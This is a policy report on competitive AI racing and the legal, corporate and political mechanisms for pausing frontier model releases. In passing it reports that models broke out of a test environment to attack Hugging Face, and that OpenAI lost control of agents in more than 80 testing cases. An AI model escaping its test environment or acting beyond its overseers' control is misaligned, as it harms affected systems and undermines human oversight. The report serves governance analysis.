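Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns beyond their original predictions in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a choice, the rival's previous Unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.863, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.863, or about 2.4. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 70 per cent of the time. In a fuller version, in which past moves and race position can alter each other's effects, the coefficient is 0.607 for a player who had just chosen Safe, which multiplies the odds by 1.8.

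The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is more fragile. If both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.3 times as high as those of a player who was level. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step ahead, which is only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, it is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. Position is also hard to separate from the rival's behaviour, since a player can fall behind only when the rival has chosen Unsafe more often.

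Even the estimated effect of the rival's last move depends on the method of analysis. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline of risk-taking, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). All the factors together explain little of the variation between choices, and the 56 per cent rate of Unsafe choices is not far from the 50 per cent expected if players picked at random. The researchers also did not control what rivals did, so the regressions show that one Unsafe choice tends to follow another, but not that the first causes the second. An experimenter could test whether it does by having a computer play the rival and choose Unsafe in randomly selected rounds.

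Earlier contest experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han make the pattern more believable. In these experiments, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Few of them involved a repeated race in which risky moves both speed a player up and add to the danger, though a 2002 patent-race experiment comes close.

The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Under the 10 per cent maximum, more players came to choose Unsafe every time. The most successful strategy under the 60 per cent maximum was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, while under the 90 per cent maximum it was to open with Safe and then copy. But the simulation matched the real players best when the simulated players gave very little weight to earnings, which again suggests that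 people's choices were very noisy.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and the loser of the race faces no danger. Nobody outside the pair can order a halt. Players can't stop to run a test, and they learn nothing about the danger ahead by choosing Safe. They also see their rival's progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a developer can hide a model from its rivals for months. The experiment had no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone, so its results can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking.

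Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policymakers should try to reduce both competitive pressure and the risk to each developer. They did not test ways to do this, but list monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns as subjects for later experiments. If players do copy their rivals, announcing a pause for testing might lead some rivals to hold back too, which a secret pause could not do.

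### What experts say about racing

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

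One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. It tied for the highest severity, with an average of 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 7 per cent.

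That is a large drop. The experts' figure for dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5 per cent, and fell only to 12 per cent, so they may think racing is easier to control than the models' capabilities. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in a single sentence, so each expert had to imagine what they would be. Some may have pictured compulsory tests before release, and others a voluntary code.

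The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most exposed but much less responsible. They also assigned fairly little responsibility to companies that supply computing power or data, even though some of these companies could cut off a developer's computing power.

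The probability estimates are probably too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk tend to be worried about it. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, only 163 took part. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own specialism. When all of them chose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five. The study also overlaps with the race experiment, since Han is one of the study's many listed authors, many of whom sat on the panel.

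Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether developers should pause or whether governments should require tests before release. They also left out how well any precaution works and what it costs. An expert could give racing the highest rating and oppose a compulsory delay without contradiction.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

People who sign an open letter take a position on what somebody should do, but the number of signatures depends on who heard about the letter and how its organisers worded it, and nobody counts the people who read it and declined. A long list of signatures also doesn't guarantee results. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. It had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

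In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They made the request on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They argued that society may need more time if AI systems start to speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

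*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, lists 1,134 people who had signed by that evening. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

The signatories were a small share of each company's workforce. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because people from all over Google signed, while the staff count covers only about 10,000 Google employees. But Trask made the estimate on the first day, when many employees may not have seen the letter. thezvi also thought that the organisers had focused on senior people,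 so the list is better evidence of what research leaders think than of what the average engineer thinks.

The letter is weak evidence that staff were pressing their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The request went to the government, and the companies gave up nothing by agreeing. Even so, 267 of the first-day signers withheld their names. Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have feared for their careers despite their employers' support.

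Signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody would stop alone and that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping but thought coordination could reduce the risk of unlikely disasters. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

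Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote in a comment that people can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A developer that accepts this has a reason to pause but no obvious point at which to resume, because the test it is waiting for doesn't exist yet.

The wording was broad enough to fit all these views. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean anything from fixing today's security failures to preventing human extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. It may be good politics, but it means the signatures show support for preparing to slow down and can't be taken as support for any particular delay.

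The letter's effect on the companies is hard to isolate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach itself had forced the company to pause training. The breach probably also prompted many of the signatures, so the letter did not necessarily cause any halt that followed it.

### The November statement on Anthropic

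The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. At least 80 people signed on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

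Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explained that the accusation centres on Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone. In Gan's race model, restraint by one developer had about a quarter of the effect of a common rule, which is much less than the critics would want but too much to dismiss as pointless.

The signers included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in computing, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster, also signed. The signatures don't measure support for pauses, because someone who opposes every pause can still object to a company that advertises caution and then abandons it. The statement also wasn't a technical test of Anthropic's models, as Exame pointed out.

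The statement's organisers hoped to reach investors. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Some investors may have stayed away or paid less because of the statement, but too few did so to stop the sale.

### How staff opinion becomes pressure

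Employees can make an immediate release more expensive, though they cannot order a pause. In the invented example used for the formal models, the developer that bore 10 per cent of the harm was $250 million worse off if it tested for a month. It would still choose to test if an immediate release would drive away researchers whose departure would cost it more than $250 million. A handful of departures could cost that much at a company that depends on a few people with rare skills.

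This pressure starts with recruitment, because a developer that promises caution attracts people who care about it and then has to keep them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. Its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, which fits this account, although Amodei's signature may also have encouraged them. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) quoted the signers of the November statement, who accused Anthropic of using a safe image to attract employees. If applicants came to believe this, the company could restore its commitments, or it could fill the posts by raising pay, without delaying deployment.

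Jacob Coxon signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report. Six weeks after signing, he announced his resignation and said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026).

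He thought Anthropic, the employer he was leaving, was sincere but "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. In his view, no company could build superhuman AI responsibly unless governments stepped in or all developers slowed down together. Anthropic could not have met either condition by testing a model for another month.

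Resignations can also leave fewer people inside a company to argue for delaying the next release, if the most worried researchers are replaced by people more comfortable with the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, spoke out without leaving. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Insiders who speak publicly give officials and journalists something to quote, and are still at the company when it makes its next decision.

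Days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC Color. The timing is consistent with pressure from staff, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and the summer's security breaches gave all of them other reasons to speak.

Staff probably have more influence over a pause when they object to a particular model, as OpenAI's researchers did before the September delay. Managers can order more tests or delay the launch on their own authority, but they cannot end an industry-wide race, no matter how many employees ask them to.

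## What the law lets governments require

Government officials need legal authority to order a delay, and few laws give anyone the power to stop an AI model. Most laws about frontier models require developers to publish, report or test, but let them decide whether to release. Several of the powers that can halt a model come from older areas of law, such as data protection and export control, that were written to address other dangers.

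The table lists the five main powers to stop a release or force a withdrawal. All are in force, though it is unsettled whether the last two are as broad as US officials say.

| Power | Who uses it | What they must show | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| EU data-protection law, Article 58 | National data-protection authorities | A breach of the rules on personal data | Temporary or permanent | National courts |
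| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration of China | Nothing: the provider must pass the checks | Until the provider passes | Administrative review or lawsuit |
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | A national security risk | Until the department lifts it | Very limited court review |
| California nuisance and unfair competition law | A judge, at the Attorney General's request | Unlawful conduct, proved in court | As long as the judge orders | Higher state courts |

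### Recall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates.

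The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and then require the developer to act. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can ask for access to source code during an evaluation. A developer that refuses a required measure risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

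According to the Act's official text (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier suggested a higher bar in September 2026, when he said the Commission could take these steps "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond.

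A developer can avoid an order by offering its own safeguards, which the Commission can then make binding. The developer could probably offer, as such a safeguard, to hold back a model until outside testers have finished.

Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the official is right, the Commission can't stop a training run merely because it fears what the finished model might do.

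The EU's voluntary code of practice, which shows developers how to comply with the Act, covers these earlier stages. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They judge this using criteria from their own safety frameworks, but the AI Office can question their judgement. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

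The Commission has taken no known formal step beyond requesting information. It sent its first requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use.

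A quick recall is unlikely. The AI Office prefers informal talks, and the unit that supervises the riskiest models is small. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms, it opened cases within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. Officials can still apply pressure by speaking out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

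### Data-protection orders and China's checks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can't run without processing what its users type, so such a ban can take it offline, as happened to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. The authority in the country where the developer has its EU headquarters normally leads, and others can act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months.

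The GDPR can also delay a launch. A company that finds a high risk to people's privacy and can't reduce it must consult the authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases. But all these powers depend on a problem with personal data, so they don't cover a model that could help someone build a weapon if it handles its users' data lawfully.

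China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Measures set no deadline for officials to finish their review. Regulators can suspend a provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem.

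The checks deal mainly with what a model tells its users. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers ask the model at least 1,000 questions on subjects such as banned political content and discrimination, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model won't carry out a cyberattack. The Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they give officials no power over training or internal deployment.

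### Export controls on access to a model

US export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department does not publish these letters and has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

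The letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was much broader. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither ground obliges officials to name a test the model could pass, so a developer has to negotiate to have the controls lifted.

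The law firm doubts that either ground covers the letter. Export rules control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter doesn't identify that item. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

Export rules also may not cover remote access, because a customer who sends a question to a model on Anthropic's servers receives an answer but not the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the department regulate such access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks the power now. However, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported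 ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

A developer has little chance of a quick appeal. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. The models returned within three weeks, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. A wilful breach of export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so a developer that receives such a letter has good reason to comply before challenging it, even if it expects to win.

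### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. No official can block a release, but the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

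The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework says it will halt at a capability threshold, the state can enforce that promise until the developer changes the framework. The developer may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement gives developers a reason to promise less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and concludes that a developer can write one document for the law and another "for real". The penalty is also small compared with the $300 million that a month's delay costs the developer in the invented example.

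New York came closer to being able to stop releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that ban and closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same duties in US state bills and in rules abroad, including duties to publish a safety framework and assess the model's risks.

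Reporting duties can miss the incidents that would justify a pause. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. California, for example, counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

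### Voluntary access and audits in Washington

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the US government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) points out that the developer still decides what to build and when to release it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order does not oblige a developer to wait for an unfinished test, and a developer has nothing to appeal because the government has not ordered it to do anything.

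Refusing may be harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. The letter to Anthropic went out ten days after President Trump signed the order, so developers know that the same government may use other powers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration was keeping the details of its framework private, so developers may not know what would satisfy it.

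Compulsory testing doesn't guarantee a delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that requires an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would therefore speed up releases, whereas it would slow them down if developers had to wait for a result.

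The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, relies on audits. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026).

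Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can report it to the board committee, but only the company can delay the release. A company that publicly promises audits under the Accord and then skips them could still be sued for misleading the public, even if the promise was voluntary.

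### How a court might treat a skipped test

Liability applies after harm has happened, but a developer that expects to be sued may test more beforehand. In a US negligence case, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the invented example, a month of testing costs the developer $300 million and avoids $500 million of expected harm. Skipping the test would be negligent under this formula, even though it would save the developer money.

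Causation is harder to prove, because the injured party must usually show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The test in the example catches exactly half of all faults, which falls just short of that standard, so a developer that carelessly skipped it could owe no damages. Skipping a more effective test carries a greater risk of liability. Some US courts award partial damages for a lost chance in medical cases, but they rarely do so in other kinds of cases.

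Courts also look at what the rest of the industry does. If every rival runs a test, a jury will wonder why the defendant did not. But following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working weather radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

A developer's own records may be even more damaging. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Under strict liability, the state would not have to prove carelessness, so a record of careful testing would protect the company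 less than it would against a negligence claim.

This use of records can discourage testing unless skipping a test also counts against the developer. A developer that runs a test, finds a fault and releases anyway may look worse in court than one that never tested. New EU rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly address this problem by extending strict liability to software and letting courts presume that a product was defective if its maker broke a mandatory safety rule or withheld relevant evidence.

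### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the complaint says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants safer tests, including better monitoring and secure test environments, because the harm came from the testing itself.

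Bonta relies on two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The state also claims public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Neither claim requires a product to have reached the market, so California may be able to use these claims against internal work that the EU official said the AI Act does not cover.

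The fines alone would have little effect on OpenAI. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) distinguishes these cases from confirmed attacks. If each case counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

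An injunction would matter more, because if a judge ordered OpenAI to secure its test environments before running certain models in them, the order would amount to a pause until the company complied. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims yet, so the complaint shows only what California thinks the law allows.

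### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay model releases. Its proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the idea to aircraft certification. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

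In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a more capable one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

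The waiting period would restrict internal deployment, but it would not by itself stop the developer from selling the model to customers in the meantime. The separate power to block covers sales. The waiting period would also be hard to enforce from outside, because only people inside the company can see which model its researchers are using. Amodei's proposal for compulsory embedded evaluators would make enforcement easier.

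A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, set a higher standard for blocking a model. The government would have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. In his November essay, Amodei said that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

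A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Unlike a pause that ends once test results are satisfactory, a permanent ban leaves developers with nothing to gain from passing tests.

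| Proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Release | Government, after outside tests | Until the risk is acceptable |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to build the next | Automatic, and an agency can extend it | 60 to 90 days or more |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | Release | A court, on proof of imminent catastrophic risk | As the court orders |
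| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI | Congress, in the law itself | Permanently |

None of these is law, and neither is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that two House members published in June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would put federal duties on large developers and suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development. It would preserve generally applicable state laws, so suits like California's could probably continue.

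### Capture, China and arbitrary officials

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this by exempting small companies, but a growing rival would eventually cross them and have to meet standards that its larger competitors had helped write. The danger is greater under the Accord, because its signatories set standards at their own meetings. Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule, as the reported lobbying against the 90-day review shows, so their influence could shorten pauses as easily as it could turn them into a barrier to newcomers.

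Critics also fear that China would catch up. Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not get ahead, and he estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it delayed the next model by just as long. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, but it would recur with every new one. Amodei proposes slowing China too, through tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Both replies work better for a wait of a few months than for a permanent ban, under which any lead would eventually run out unless China agreed to a ban too.

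Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. In his June essay, Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not explain what the protection would be. He also limited the power to block to the four dangers. The Commerce Department's letter shows why the details matter. It was secret, applied to one company and set no standard for release. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had already labelled a supply chain risk.

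The leaked bill dealt with this by requiring the government to go to court first. Unless a judge acts quickly, though, the model may be on sale during the case, and it is hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before anyone has used the model. If an agency can block the model first, the developer loses sales during the appeal, even if the developer turns out to be right. US food law divides the risk by limiting how long the agency can act alone. The Food and Drug Administration can detain suspect food without a court order for up to 20 days, or up to 30 if it needs the time to go to court, and the owner can appeal in the meantime. A similar rule for AI would give testers about as much time as the June order does, but the developer would have to wait.

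## What charters, contracts, insurance and shareholders' rights allow

Congress has not given any agency the power to halt a release because a model is unsafe, but OpenAI's governing documents give that power to a small committee of its nonprofit parent. At other developers, anyone who wants a halt has to work through directors, contracts or votes. Each route leaves a different way to overrule a halt, and some of the documents that set the terms are not public.

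### OpenAI's committee and its undertakings to two states

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. When it took this form in October 2025, OpenAI made written commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities and could have sued to block the change.

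The undertakings let the nonprofit's safety and security committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee can therefore justify a costly delay without arguing that it will pay for itself. Its authority over training is less clear, because halting a release is the strongest measure the undertakings name.

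The nonprofit's board could get around the committee by replacing its members, as boards normally can with their own committees. To reduce the overlap between the two boards, OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board, but two directors cannot outvote the rest. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general about significant changes to its governance, which makes it hard to weaken the committee quietly but doesn't oblige the committee to use its power.

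A board with the legal authority to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity campaigned against the decision. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Altman returned five days later and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. None of these groups could outvote the board, but OpenAI could not have continued without its employees and Microsoft, its main source of computing power.

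### The joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a formal veto over each other's most capable products, through a joint deployment safety board they set up in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4.

It is unclear whether the veto still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. Their announcement covered Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent, its rights to OpenAI's technology and its freedom to pursue advanced AI without OpenAI, but did not mention the joint board. The full contract is private, so the board may still meet, or the companies may have disbanded it without an announcement.

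### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, according to its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

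Neither share carries a vote on whether to release a model. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to order a delay, or replace them with directors who would. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. The board has a safety and risk committee of two, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

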